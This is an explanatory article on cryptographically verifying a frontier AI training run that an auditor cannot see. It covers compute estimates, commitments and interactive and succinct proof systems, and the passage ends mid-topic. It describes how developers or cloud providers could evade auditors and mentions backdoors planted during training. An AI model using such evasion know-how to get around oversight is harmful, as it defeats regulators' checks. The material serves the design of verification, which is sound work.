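# Verifying a declared frontier training run in the cloud without seeing the weights or data

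## What would an auditor check about a training run it cannot see?

To train a large AI model, a company runs thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), for weeks or months. The chips adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its training text well. Anyone with a copy of the weights has the model. Some governments now impose duties on companies based on how much computation went into a model, but regulators still depend on the company's own report of what it trained and how (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*). An outsider with the weights, data and code could at least start to check that report, but few companies would hand those over.

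The question is how much an outsider can establish without seeing the weights or data. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* defines verification roughly as one party's ability to vouch for what another party did without compromising the security of the AI system or the owner's proprietary information. Cryptographers have long studied part of this problem, how to check work done by an untrusted server, but its application to AI is new. Just over 100 researchers and engineers attended a workshop on the subject held by the research organisation FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety in May 2026, according to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

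### The three parties and their secrets

The developer owns the weights, the data and the training code. The cloud provider owns the machines and executes the run on them. The auditor is a third party who receives a description of the run, called the declared run, and has to decide whether to believe it. The description sets out the training procedure, identifies the data without disclosing them, and gives an amount of compute. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) borrow two terms from computer security, the prover, who produces evidence, and the verifier, who checks it. Here the auditor is the verifier. The prover can be the developer, the provider or both together, and it matters a good deal which of these it is.

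The auditor starts with only the declaration. The developer knows everything about the run except whether the provider executed it faithfully. The provider knows how many chips ran and for how long, and can read their memory unless the hardware prevents it.

All three parties have information to keep secret. Baker and colleagues describe the developer's weights and algorithms as the core intellectual property of an AI company, worth money to whoever obtains them. Facts about data centres are less sensitive, though the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even a location or a capacity figure can reveal strategic information. The auditor wants to hide which parts of the run it will inspect. In the scheme of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the auditor fixes a secret random seed before training starts and reveals it only once the developer can no longer alter the record.

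Sometimes the developer and the provider are the same company, as when Meta trained its Llama 3 models on its own clusters. The developer then needs no protection from the provider, but the auditor's job is just as hard.

### Two ways to cheat

In one kind of fraud, the provider bills its customer for the whole run but does less. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studies this case, with a model owner, an untrusted provider and a committee that audits the provider's work. The provider can skip part of the data, reuse stale intermediate results, or compute with less numerical precision than it promised. It can also tamper with the training to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger. Testing the finished model is a weak defence, because in the paper's experiments a targeted manipulation changed chosen predictions while the overall benchmark scores hardly moved.

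In the other kind, the developer and the provider both know what happened and together mislead the auditor. Perhaps they want to stay below a compute limit, or they trained on data they had promised to leave out. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, calls this opponent a "covert adversary", who breaks a rule only if it can still appear to comply.

A defence against a provider that cheats the developer may do little against a provider and developer who collude, for two reasons. First, a cheated developer is on the auditor's side and may be willing to open its files. Su and colleagues, for example, have the model owner publish the task, including the training data, and offer no data privacy once a dispute begins. A colluding developer will disclose as little as it can. Second, a provider that skimps does so to save money, so making cheating unprofitable is enough to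 deter it. OVIG does this by taking the deposit of any provider that fails an audit. Shavit, however, allows for a prover who would pay double the cost of the run to get away with a violation. A check that works only because forging a record costs more than honest training would therefore protect the developer but not the auditor.

If the developer lies but the provider is honest, the provider is a useful witness, at least to how many chips the developer used and for how long. But an outsider may find it hard to tell an honest provider from a complicit one. Baker and colleagues suggest a duty to report violations, so that a provider's silence would count against it. An auditor who can't be sure the provider is honest has to plan for collusion.

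### Four claims inside one

The statement "They ran the declared run" contains at least four claims, and the two kinds of fraud affect them differently.

| Claim | If the provider cheats the developer | If both mislead the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| The run followed the declared procedure | The provider skips work or lowers the numerical precision | They train a larger model, or add a phase of training that the declaration omits |
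| The run used the declared data | The provider drops or alters examples | They train on data outside the declared set |
| The run spent the stated compute | The provider spends less than it bills for | They spend more than they declare |
| Nothing further ran | The developer has little at stake | They go on training off the record |

A customer wants to know that the provider did at least the stated amount of computation, while a regulator with a compute limit wants to know that nobody did more. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other, and most techniques for checking outsourced work were designed for customers.

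Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues identify three ways a developer could use more compute than it declares: training a larger model, using more data, or running more steps. The compute claim therefore depends on the claims about procedure and data. If those are true, an auditor can calculate the compute of the declared run from them.

No amount of evidence about the declared run can settle the claim that nothing further ran. Shavit notes that if companies voluntarily published records of their runs, the records would not show that they had trained no other models. One simple trick is to report a long run as several short ones, each "starting" where the last one ended. Evidence about this claim has to come from outside the run, for instance from the chips' electricity use. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) measured the current that a GPU drew and flagged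 at least 99.9% of the time windows in which the GPU was secretly training. However, the declared work in that test was idling and inference (running a finished model), so the method had to distinguish training from other activity, whereas an auditor of a declared training run has to distinguish it from a slightly longer one.

All four claims concern whether the declaration is accurate. Baker and colleagues separate this from whether the declared run was allowed, since a developer can accurately declare a forbidden run.

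### Training steps, and how to count them

A language model reads text as tokens, fragments of about four characters each. Each training step uses one batch of tokens to update the weights once. In the forward pass, the chips run the batch through the model and compute a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted each next token. In the backward pass, they work back through the layers to compute the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The optimiser then moves each weight a little in the direction that should lower the loss. Many optimisers also keep information between steps. For example, AdamW, which Meta used for Llama 3, keeps running averages of past gradients.

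Write w for the weights, s for the optimiser's memory and B for the batch. Step t is then

gₜ = ∇L(wₜ, Bₜ)

(wₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₁) = U(wₜ, sₜ, gₜ)

where L is the loss, ∇L its gradient and U the optimiser's update rule. A checkpoint is a saved copy of wₜ and sₜ. Since every step starts from the result of the one before, a run is a long chain, and anyone who holds a checkpoint, the next batch and the procedure can recompute the next link. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which deals with the auditing of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), builds its check in just this order. The checker compares the stored weights and optimiser state with fingerprints recorded during training, then repeats the forward pass, the backward pass and the update, and rejects the step if the numbers differ by more than a set tolerance.

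The unit for compute is the FLOP, one floating-point arithmetic operation. Nearly all the work in a step is matrix multiplication, in which each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. That makes 2 FLOP per weight per token in the forward pass, and the operation counts for Llama 3 in *LIMINAL* (2025) carry this factor of 2 in every matrix product. The backward pass needs two products of the same size, one to get the gradient for the layer's own weights and one to pass the gradient on to the layer before it, which adds 4. With N weights (or parameters) and D tokens, the total is

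C ≈ 6 × N × D

The rule leaves out some smaller computations, such as the optimiser's arithmetic and the multiplications that compare tokens with one another, which grow with the length of the text the model reads at once.

Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 3.8 × 10²⁵. For most of the run a batch held 16 million tokens, so one step took about 3.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Counting the smaller batches used early on, the whole run comes to roughly 1.15 million steps.

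An auditor can also estimate compute from the hardware. Meta got about 400 trillion FLOP per second from each of 16,384 GPUs. At that rate, a step takes about six seconds, and 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP take about 67 days without interruption. In practice, the job stopped 466 times in one 54-day period. The European Commission accepts either kind of estimate from companies under its AI Act, which presumes a systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, as the law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains. One of the Commission's examples, reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, using 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which matches the rule's result.

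To use these formulas, though, an auditor must rely on the developer for N and D and on the provider for the GPU-hours. N can also be misleading. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and the rule should count only that fraction. *UberWeb* (2026) lists one such model, Trinity Large, with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, trained on 17 trillion tokens. That comes to 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total parameter count would give 4.1 × 10²⁵, which is above the European threshold instead of below it. Whether a run crosses a legal threshold can therefore depend on a detail of the architecture that the developer would like to keep private.

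### Fixing hidden data in advance

An auditor that cannot see the data can at least use a hash function to make sure that they do not change. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, and cryptographers design the function so that nobody can feasibly find two files that share one. A developer who publishes a file's hash commits to that file. To "open" the commitment later, the developer shows the file, and anyone can hash it again and compare the result with the published hash.

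A hash alone does not always keep the file secret, because an auditor who can guess the contents can hash the guess and see whether the two hashes match. The usual remedy is to add a random string to the file before hashing and keep that string private until the opening.

One hash over an entire dataset would force the developer to show everything in order to open anything. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing in pairs. For four items A, B, C and D:

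```
               root = H(hAB, hCD)
              /                  \
    hAB = H(hA, hB)        hCD = H(hC, hD)
      /        \              /        \
 hA = H(A)  hB = H(B)    hC = H(C)  hD = H(D)
```

The developer publishes only the root. If the auditor asks for the third item, the developer hands over C, hD and hAB. The auditor hashes C to get hC, combines it with hD to get hCD, combines that with hAB, and compares the result with the published root. If they match, C was the third item when the developer published the root. The auditor has not seen A, B or D, but it has seen hD. If it guessed that D was a well-known web page, it could hash that page and check the guess against hD. To prevent this, the developer can add a separate random string to every item before hashing.

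Each doubling of the dataset adds one hash to the path. Llama 3's 15.6 trillion tokens, cut into sequences of 8,192, make about 1.9 billion items, so a path through that tree has 31 hashes and takes up about a kilobyte.

### What a proof has to guarantee

Opening a commitment still reveals its contents to the auditor. For the auditor to check a training step without seeing the weights or data, the developer would have to prove a statement about hidden values, such as "I know weights and a batch that match these commitments, and applying the declared update to them produces weights that match the next commitment." Cryptographers require three properties of such a proof.

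Completeness means that the verifier accepts an honest prover, which is not trivial to achieve for training. In their completeness argument, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume that repeating a computation gives a bit-for-bit identical result, which GPUs do not ordinarily guarantee. Su and colleagues compare recomputed numbers within a margin instead of producing a cryptographic proof, but they still rejected a small share of honest work, below 0.5% when the training configuration stayed fixed.

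Soundness means that a false statement gets through only with a small, stated probability, whatever the prover tries. This is too weak for commitments. A hash maps endless possible files to 256-bit strings, so some file almost certainly matches any given string, and proving that "there exists a dataset with this hash" tells the auditor almost nothing. The auditor needs assurance that the prover actually has the dataset. The stronger property that provides it is called knowledge soundness, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list it among their requirements.

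A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from it beyond the truth of the statement. Formally, the verifier must be able to produce a convincing imitation of the whole exchange without the secret, which shows that it cannot have learned the secret from the exchange. The statement and any information surrounding it remain public. In the protocol of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the auditor would still learn the length of the run and could infer the model's number of layers and approximate size.

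### What a developer could commit to, and what that leaves open

Before training, a developer could commit to three things: the initial weights, the dataset, and the procedure, meaning the architecture, the optimiser and its settings, the numerical precision and the random seeds. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues combine them in a single published value,

h = H( H(procedure) ‖ root(dataset) ‖ root(w₀) )

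where ‖ joins strings end to end.

Shavit observes that a developer who commits before the run does not yet know which weights it will pass through, so the developer cannot work backward from them to invent a training history. He also proposes generating the initial weights from a known random-number generator and a short seed, so that the auditor can confirm the run started from scratch. This prevents a developer from passing off a long run as several short ones.

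Real runs do not fit this scheme neatly, because the data can change during training. While training Llama 3, Meta raised the share of non-English text, added more recent web pages and cut back on data that had turned out to be poor. A dataset root from the first day would not have matched that run, so even an honest developer would have had to publish amendments along the way. Shavit sees a similar obstacle in reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own data during training and the developer cannot commit to that data beforehand.

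The larger gap is that a commitment takes almost no work to make. A developer can hash a dataset, a procedure and a set of random weights, publish the result, and then train something else or nothing at all. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call such a value, taken alone, "a signed declaration of intent with no tie to physical work". Committing to every intermediate result as well does not close the gap, because the developer also produces those values and could fabricate a consistent set for a computation that never took place.

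The auditor needs evidence that links the commitments to one another. In *ZkAudit*, a system described in the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the developer commits to the dataset and the final weights, then proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) follows the same order for a finished model, with the company committing to the model and then proving that each response came from it. With a sound training proof, the auditor would know that the final weights follow from the declared data and procedure, but not what else the provider's chips had been doing during the run.

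## How can a weak verifier check a stronger server's computation?

An auditor could check a training run by repeating it, but that would take a cluster the size of the provider's. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have looked for checks that need less computation, usually for a simpler case in which a client with a weak computer sends a task to a strong server and wants to know whether the answer is right. The client knows the task and the input, and lacks only the computing power to do the work itself.

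### Checking a matrix product

Matrix multiplication, which is most of the work in a training step, is much easier to check than to do. Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test for it in 1977. To check a server's claim that the product of two matrices A and B is C, the client picks a random vector r whose entries are 0 or 1, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares that with C times r. The two results always match if C is correct, and there is a good chance they differ if C is wrong.

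Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). A dishonest server returns C′, which has 51 in place of 50. The client can pick any of four vectors:

| r | A(Br) | Cr (right answer) | C′r (wrong answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 50) | (22, **51**) |
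| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 93) | (41, **94**) |

Two of the four vectors expose the wrong answer, so a client who picks one at random catches it half the time. The test catches any wrong answer at least half the time. If C′ differs from AB somewhere in column j, changing only the j-th entry of r from 0 to 1 changes A(Br) − C′r, so the difference cannot be zero both times. A wrong answer has less than one chance in a million of passing twenty tests with fresh random vectors. The client can also draw the entries of r from p numbers instead of two, which reduces the chance that a wrong answer passes a single test to at most 1/p.

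Multiplying two n × n matrices in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications. The test needs only three matrix-vector products, or 3n² multiplications. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, that is 300 million multiplications instead of a trillion. Running the test twenty times still takes about 170 times fewer multiplications than redoing the work.

However, a neural network alternates matrix products with other operations, so a client with only this test would have to receive and check every intermediate matrix. The test also requires exact equality, which rounding in GPU arithmetic breaks even when the server is honest. The client needs a different tool to check a long computation from its input and output alone.

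### Sumcheck, round by round

Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published the sumcheck protocol in 1992. It lets a verifier check a sum with too many terms to add up. The terms are the values of a polynomial g at every combination of zeros and ones for its variables. All arithmetic is modulo a prime p, so both parties replace each number with its remainder after division by p. Real systems use a very large prime, but 101 is enough for an example.

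Let g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 2x₁ + x₁x₂ + 3x₂x₃. The prover claims that the values of g at the eight combinations of zeros and ones add up to 16.

In **round 1**, the prover leaves x₁ open, sums over the other two variables, and sends the result, h₁(x₁) = 10x₁ + 3. The verifier checks that h₁(0) + h₁(1) = 3 + 13 = 16. It then picks a random number for x₁, say 5, and computes h₁(5) = 53. The prover must then show that the terms with x₁ = 5 add up to 53.

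In **round 2**, x₁ is fixed at 5 and the prover sends h₂(x₂) = 13x₂ + 20. The verifier checks that h₂(0) + h₂(1) = 20 + 33 = 53, then picks x₂ = 7 and computes h₂(7) = 111 ≡ 10 (mod 101).

**Round 3.** The prover sends h₃(x₃) = 21x₃ + 45. The verifier checks that 45 + 66 = 111, which is again 10 modulo 101. It picks x₃ = 2 and gets h₃(2) = 87.

**Final check.** The verifier computes g(5, 7, 2) itself. The answer is 10 + 35 + 42 = 87, so it accepts.

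Suppose the prover instead claims 17. The true h₁ would fail the first check, so the prover has to send a different line, such as 11x₁ + 3, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 17. At x₁ = 5 this line gives 58 instead of the true 53, so the prover enters round 2 with another false claim to defend. Two different lines meet in at most one point, and the prover is left with a true claim only if the verifier happens to pick that point. This could happen in any of the three rounds, so a false claim passes with probability at most 3/101. In general, with n variables and no variable raised above the power d, the probability is at most nd/p. With p = 2⁶¹ − 1, the bound in this example would fall to about one in 8 × 10¹⁷.

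The prover must send its line before it learns the verifier's random number. Otherwise, it could choose a false line that crosses the true one at that point.

Eight terms are easy to add directly, but a sum over 30 variables has more than a billion terms. The verifier would still need only 30 rounds and one evaluation of g. *The Sum-check Protocol*, from a16z crypto, describes the protocol as a way to reduce a sum over all the inputs to an evaluation at a single input.

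### Checking a whole circuit

In 2008 Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum used sumcheck to check general computations. Their protocol, known as GKR, treats a computation as an arithmetic circuit, which consists of layers of addition and multiplication gates, where each layer takes its inputs from the one before.

Take a circuit that squares four inputs, adds the squares in pairs, and adds the two sums. With inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4, the layers hold (1, 4, 9, 16), then (5, 25), then 30. The protocol encodes each layer as a polynomial that passes through its values:

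- the pair sums 5 and 25 become V(y) = 5 + 20y, which is 5 at y = 0 and 25 at y = 1
- the four squares become S(y, z) = 1 + 8y + 3z + 4yz
- the four inputs become X(y, z) = 1 + 2y + z

If even one gate value in a layer is wrong, the polynomial for that layer differs from the correct one at almost every point, so checking it at one random point is very likely to reveal the error.

The prover states the output, 30, and the verifier works backward. The output should equal V(0) + V(1), so the prover sends V, and the verifier checks that 5 + 25 = 30 and picks y = 6. The claim is now that V(6) = 125. V(6) should equal S(6, 0) + S(6, 1), so the prover sends S(6, z) = 49 + 27z. The verifier checks that 49 + 76 = 125 and picks z = 3, which leaves the claim that S(6, 3) = 130. One more sumcheck turns this claim about the squares into a claim about X at some random point. The verifier knows the inputs,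 so it can finish the check by computing that value itself, without squaring any of the inputs.

Most circuits are less tidy, and a gate may take its inputs from any two gates in the layer before it. Thaler (2017), in *The GKR Protocol and Its Efficient Implementation*, gives the general rule. If Wᵢ encodes the values in layer i, counting from the output, then

Wᵢ(z) = Σ [ addᵢ(z, b, c) · (Wᵢ₊₁(b) + Wᵢ₊₁(c)) + multᵢ(z, b, c) · Wᵢ₊₁(b) · Wᵢ₊₁(c) ]

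The sum runs over all pairs of gates b and c in layer i + 1. The function addᵢ is 1 if gate z adds gates b and c, and 0 otherwise, and multᵢ does the same for multiplication. Sumcheck on this formula ends with two claims about layer i + 1, one at b and one at c. Checking both separately would double the number of claims at every layer. Instead, the prover describes Wᵢ₊₁ along the line through the two points, and the verifier picks a random point on that line, which leaves one claim to check in the next layer.

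The verifier also has to evaluate addᵢ and multᵢ, which describe the wiring. If the wiring were arbitrary, reading it would take as long as running the circuit. GKR is therefore efficient for circuits whose wiring follows a short rule, as it does in matrix multiplication.

Before the GKR protocol, described in the full version of *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017), even an honest prover needed an impractical amount of time. For a circuit with S gates in d layers and n inputs, the GKR verifier's time is roughly n + d log S. By Thaler's account, a direct implementation of the prover would take time proportional to S³, which later work cut to S log S. With a million gates in 20 layers, the verifier does a few hundred operations beyond reading the input, and the later work reduces the prover's operations from about 10¹⁸ to about 20 million.

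The protocol works against a cheating prover with any amount of computing power, as long as the prover cannot predict the verifier's random choices. But the work it requires grows with the depth of the circuit, so it suits computations that run mostly in parallel. A training run is a long chain of steps, so its circuit is very deep.

### One message each way

GKR requires the two parties to exchange messages over many rounds. In 2010 Gennaro, Gentry and Parno formally defined *verifiable computation*, in which the client sends one message and gets one back. Their definition has four procedures. The client first generates a public key and a secret key for the function it wants to outsource. For each input, it sends the worker an encoded version and keeps a secret value. The worker computes on the encoded input and returns an encoded output. Finally, the client uses the secret key and secret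 value to decode the output or reject it.

The preparation may take as much computation as running the function, but the client does it only once, and checking each answer afterwards must take less computation than producing it. So the definition suits a function that the client will use many times. If the function were an entire training run, the auditor's preparation would take about as much computation as the run. The preparation might be worthwhile for a single training step, which a large run repeats more than a million times.

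To meet their definition, Gennaro, Gentry and Parno combined garbled circuits with fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting them. To make a garbled circuit, the client turns the function into logic gates and gives every wire two random strings, one for 0 and one for 1. The client encrypts each gate's output strings so that a worker who holds one string for each input wire can decrypt only the correct output string. The worker could pass off a wrong answer only by guessing a string it has never seen. A garbled circuit is safe for only one input, because a worker with the strings for two inputs could mix them. The client therefore encrypts the strings again with fully homomorphic encryption, using a new key for each input.

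The worker never learns the input or the output. That would protect a developer from a curious provider, but it hides nothing from the party that checks the result. The checking key also has to stay secret, and Parno, Howell and colleagues warn in *Pinocchio* (2013) that with schemes of this type, even revealing whether an answer passed can help an attacker. This is a problem for an auditor, who usually has to announce the findings. The scheme is also extremely slow. When Parno and colleagues compared earlier general-purpose methods on matrices with at most about a hundred rows, those using homomorphic encryption or early proof techniques would have needed between hundreds and trillions of years for one proof.

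### Pinocchio and the short proof

Parno and colleagues built Pinocchio to produce proofs that anyone can check with a public key. It translates a program written in a subset of the C language into an arithmetic circuit, then reduces the check that every gate is correct to a check that one polynomial divides another.

A circuit with two multiplication gates is enough to show how. Gate 1 multiplies 4 by 5 and gets 20. Gate 2 multiplies 2 + 3 by the result of gate 1 and gets 100. The prover finds one polynomial for the left inputs, one for the right inputs and one for the outputs, each taking the value for gate 1 at x = 1 and the value for gate 2 at x = 2:

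L(x) = x + 3

R(x) = 15x − 10

O(x) = 80x − 60

If both gates are correct, L(x) · R(x) − O(x) is zero at x = 1 and at x = 2, so (x − 1)(x − 2) divides it exactly. Here the expression is 15x² − 45x + 30, which equals 15(x − 1)(x − 2). If the prover claims an output of 101, the expression becomes 15x² − 46x + 31. This equals −1 at x = 2, so dividing it by (x − 1)(x − 2) leaves a remainder.

For a circuit with a million gates, these polynomials are enormous, but the verifier doesn't need to see them. As in sumcheck, it only needs to test the equation at one random point, s, but here it doesn't have to question the prover. Whoever prepares the keys chooses s in advance and publishes it only in disguised form, as a number g raised to s, to s², and so on. The prover can combine these powers to compute the disguised values of its polynomials at s without learning s, and an operation called a pairing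 lets the verifier test the equation on those values. The proof is 288 bytes, however long the computation was.

Anyone who knows s can forge proofs, because it is easy to invent polynomials that satisfy the equation at one known point. Pinocchio therefore needs a *trusted setup*, in which someone generates s and then destroys it. A developer could not be allowed to do this alone. The auditor could do it, or several parties could each contribute part of the secret, so that forgery would require all of them to collude.

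Pinocchio also relies on hardness assumptions, which hold that certain problems about the disguised values are infeasible to solve. Parno and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions belong to a class that is difficult to test, and that researchers have disproved some assumptions in that class. They also cite a result by Gentry and Wichs suggesting that short one-message proofs for general statements can hardly avoid such assumptions.

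The prover did far more work than the verifier in the measurements. On one core of a laptop, multiplying two 110 × 110 matrices directly took 15.5 milliseconds. Preparing the keys took five minutes, and producing the proof took almost 19 minutes, about 73,000 times as long as the multiplication. Checking the proof with the public key took 0.9 seconds, longer than doing the multiplication, mostly because the verifier has to process all 36,300 inputs and outputs. A holder of the secret values could check it in 15.4 milliseconds, only 0.1 milliseconds less than multiplying directly. The scheme did better on programs with few inputs and a lot of arithmetic between input and output, and worse on programs full of comparisons or operations on individual bits, which translate poorly into additions and multiplications.

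### SNARKs, and replacing the verifier with a hash

Pinocchio is an early practical example of a SNARK, a succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge. Cryptographers say "argument" instead of "proof" when soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power. Provers have become faster since 2013, but Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues still put the typical overhead at 1,000 times or more in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), because a SNARK adds slow cryptographic operations to every elementary step. They note that training can tolerate slower proofs than inference because it happens less often. Even so, a thousandfold slowdown would turn a two-month training run into one of more than 160 years on the same machines.

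Fiat and Shamir's method also gives a one-message proof, but without a secret point. In an interactive protocol such as sumcheck, the verifier sends only random numbers, called challenges. Fiat and Shamir's method gets these from a hash function instead. In the example above, the prover would hash its claim of 16 together with h₁ and use the result, modulo 101, as x₁. It would then hash everything so far to get x₂, and so on. Anyone can recompute the hashes later. If the prover changes a polynomial to suit a challenge, the hash changes, and so does the challenge.

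A one-message proof is also more useful to an auditor who reports to a regulator, because the regulator could check it without trusting the auditor. A record of an interactive proof convinces only the person who chose the random numbers, since anyone else might suspect that the two parties agreed on them beforehand.

Goldwasser and colleagues describe how Kilian and Micali had used hashing to verify general computations by the mid-1990s. In Kilian's method, the prover rewrites its record of the computation in a highly redundant format, so that an error anywhere shows up in many places, and publishes a Merkle root of the result. The verifier asks for a few random positions, and the prover reveals them and shows that they match the root. Micali removed the need for this exchange by deriving the positions from a hash. Neither method needs a trusted setup.

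One-message versions need a good hash function, but the usual argument for their security assumes more than that. It treats the hash as a perfectly random function that all parties can consult, which cryptographers call the random-oracle model. No real hash function is perfectly random, and Goldwasser and colleagues call it "highly questionable" whether any real function could fully replace one. Most of the known failures come from protocols that researchers designed to fail, and the model is widely used in practice. A more everyday danger is that the prover can retry in private. It can change its first message and hash again until it gets a favorable challenge, so the error probability must be small enough that cheating is unlikely to succeed even after as many attempts as the prover's computers can make.

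### Proofs about proofs, and proofs for ordinary programs

Because a SNARK is quick to check, a prover can include the check in another computation and prove that computation too. A prover who has a proof for steps 1 to t can produce a new one showing that the earlier proof is valid and that step t + 1 is also correct. Repeating this gives a single short proof for a chain of any length. Alternatively, many machines can prove separate segments at once and merge the proofs in pairs. Cryptographers call this recursive composition. It suits a chain of training steps, and the prover never has to hold the whole run in memory.

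Each merge adds the work of proving that the checks passed. The theoretical support for security is also weaker than for a single proof. For proofs that rely on the random-oracle model, the inner check must include a hash function's actual code, but the model treats the hash as a random function with no code. Engineers generally accept using a real hash function here as a reasonable heuristic.

Translating a program into equations takes expert work, and mistakes can make a proof worthless. A zkVM avoids translating each program by using one fixed set of equations for a simple processor. The developer compiles an ordinary program for that processor, and the proof shows that the processor executed every instruction correctly. Jolt, a zkVM documented by a16z crypto, uses sumcheck to prove this. An auditor could then inspect the training program as normal code, if the developer was willing to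 show it.

This convenience adds to the proving overhead, because the proof has to cover the processor's bookkeeping as well as the arithmetic. A zkVM is also poorly suited to training, where the useful work is huge matrix products on GPUs. Despite the name, some zkVMs produce proofs that are short but not zero-knowledge, which would be enough for a customer but not for a developer with secret weights.

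### An early test on neural networks

A verification system built for one kind of computation can need far less computing power than a general one. *SafetyNets* (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017) applied a GKR-style protocol to neural networks run on an untrusted cloud.

Their method uses the fact that each layer of a network is mostly a matrix product, Z = WY, where W holds the weights and Y the outputs of the previous layer. Once each matrix is encoded as a polynomial, the product becomes a sum:

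Z(q, r) = Σⱼ W(q, j) · Y(j, r)

The client picks q and r at random, and sumcheck reduces the claim about Z to one claim about W and another about Y. The client knows the weights, so it checks the claim about W directly. The protocol then reduces the claim about Y to claims about the previous layer, and so on back to the input.

Ghodsi and colleagues had to restrict the kind of network SafetyNets can verify. Between matrix products, a network applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, often one that replaces negative values with zero. That function is not a polynomial, so SafetyNets squares each number instead. It allows other functions only in the last layer, which the client computes itself. Where many image networks take the maximum of neighbouring values, SafetyNets takes the sum. All numbers must be integers modulo a prime, so the researchers trained the networks with normal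 arithmetic and then scaled and rounded the weights. More precise scaling made the numbers larger, and repeated squaring could push them past the prime's limit. For two of the three tasks, the researchers had to replace the prime 2⁶¹ − 1 with the much larger 2¹²⁷ − 1.

The restricted networks still did well on the small tasks of the time, with an error of 0.63% on handwritten digits. For a four-layer speech network, the client could check the computation 8 to 82 times faster than it could run the network itself. The saving was largest on the largest batches because the client reads the weights only once per batch. The client and server exchanged less than 8 kilobytes, and producing the proof added only 5% to the server's time.

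The protocol's 5% overhead is far smaller than Pinocchio's factor of 73,000. Much of the difference reflects a real gain in efficiency, since sumcheck needs no computationally heavy cryptography and the protocol exploits the structure of matrix products. But the 5% is measured against a version of the network that already ran in modular arithmetic on a laptop processor, not against normal execution on a GPU. The protocol also covers only inference. The probability of missing a wrong answer was below 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion. That is low enough for a live exchange, where a cheater gets one attempt, but it would offer little protection if the server could retry against a hash function.

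### When the verifier may not see the input

SafetyNets hides neither the weights nor the input from the client, who needs both to finish the check. In GKR too, as Thaler points out, the verifier can check the last claim without help because it sees the input. An auditor of a frontier run sees neither the weights nor the data, so it could work back to the first layer but couldn't finish the check. Asking for the inputs and rerunning the work wouldn't solve the problem. Xing, Zhang and colleagues reject that option in *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) because it would destroy the privacy of the data and burden the verifier.

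The verifier needs very little from the input. In the circuit example, it needed only the value of X at one random point. The developer can commit to the polynomial that encodes its weights and data before the proof starts, then reveal the polynomial's value at the point the auditor picks, with evidence that the value comes from the committed polynomial. Cryptographers call this a polynomial commitment. It also means the auditor doesn't have to read trillions of tokens. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a verifier who can get such values from a reliable source no longer needs time proportional to the length of the input.

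Even with a commitment, the prover's other messages can still leak information. When the prover in the example sent V(y) = 5 + 20y, it revealed that the squares of the first two inputs add up to 5. If the inputs are positive whole numbers, they can only be 1 and 2. The messages about a real network would similarly contain sums over its weights, so the auditor's version of the protocol must also be zero-knowledge. Goldwasser and colleagues do this with a standard conversion, in which the prover sends commitments to its messages instead of the messages themselves, then proves in zero knowledge that the hidden messages would have passed every check.

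Pinocchio can handle secrets more directly because it lets the prover supply a private input. In one test, making the proof zero-knowledge added only about 0.1% to the proving time. A private input alone would let the developer choose convenient weights and data after the fact, so the program has to take the published commitments as public inputs and check that the private values match them. That check requires proving hashes, which is slow. Pinocchio needed 15.7 seconds to prove a single hash of a 52-byte message with SHA-1, an older hash function. Cryptographers have since designed hash functions that take much less computation to prove, but a frontier dataset would still need an enormous number of hashes.

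Whoever produces the proof must be able to read the weights and data, so a developer who doesn't trust the provider with them would have to do the proving itself. Either way, the proof covers only the values behind the commitments. If the developer committed to a different dataset from the one it described to the auditor, and trained correctly on the committed one, the proof would still pass.

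## Can an auditor confirm which data were held and used without reading them?

A developer who publishes a Merkle root commits to a particular dataset, but could delete the data the next day without changing the root. Cloud customers faced a similar problem before AI auditors did. A customer who uploads a file and deletes the local copy wants to check that the storage provider still has the file without downloading it. The provider may have a reason to cheat, since it can delete files that nobody opens and sell the same space to someone else.

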